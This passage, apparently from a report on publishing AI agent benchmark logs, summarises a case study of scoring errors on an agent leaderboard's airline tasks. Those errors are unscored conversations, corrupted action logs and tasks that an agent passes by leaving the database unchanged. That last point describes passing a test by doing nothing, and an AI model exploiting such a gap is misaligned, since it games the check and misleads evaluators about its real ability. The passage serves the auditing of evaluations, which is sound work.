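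The best evidence for publishing detailed results comes from *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), which examined logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard without rerunning any agents. Across nine models and the 41 airline tasks that involved looking up or changing data, a general-purpose agent program appeared to be 13 points less accurate than one designed for customer service.

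The benchmark scores a conversation only after it formally ends, and the general-purpose program often finished without triggering the scoring. The benchmark scored only 51% of that program's conversations, compared with 98% of the other program's, and counted the rest as failures. When Liu scored those unscored conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose program's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, eliminating the gap between the two programs.

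Much of this gain came from tasks that an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, so it could pass some of them by doing nothing. On tasks that required changing the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The result shows that the original comparison was unfair, but not that the two programs serve customers equally well.

Liu also found errors in the published logs. In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions included steps that the scoring program had taken to check the answer. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the log contained the complete correct sequence of actions. Anyone who studied or trained on these lists without noticing the errors would have credited agents with actions they hadn't taken.

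Without the published logs, an outsider would have had to rerun the agents to find these errors. However, this is a case study with no comparison group, so it can't show how many more errors people find when logs are public. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give two groups of auditors the same benchmark and the same number of hours but show the logs to only one group.

Publishing logs also helps only if someone audits them, as Liu points out. Kapoor and colleagues shared their logs in October 2025, but Liu did not report the errors until September 2026. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but as of 3 November 2026 they had not changed the scores.
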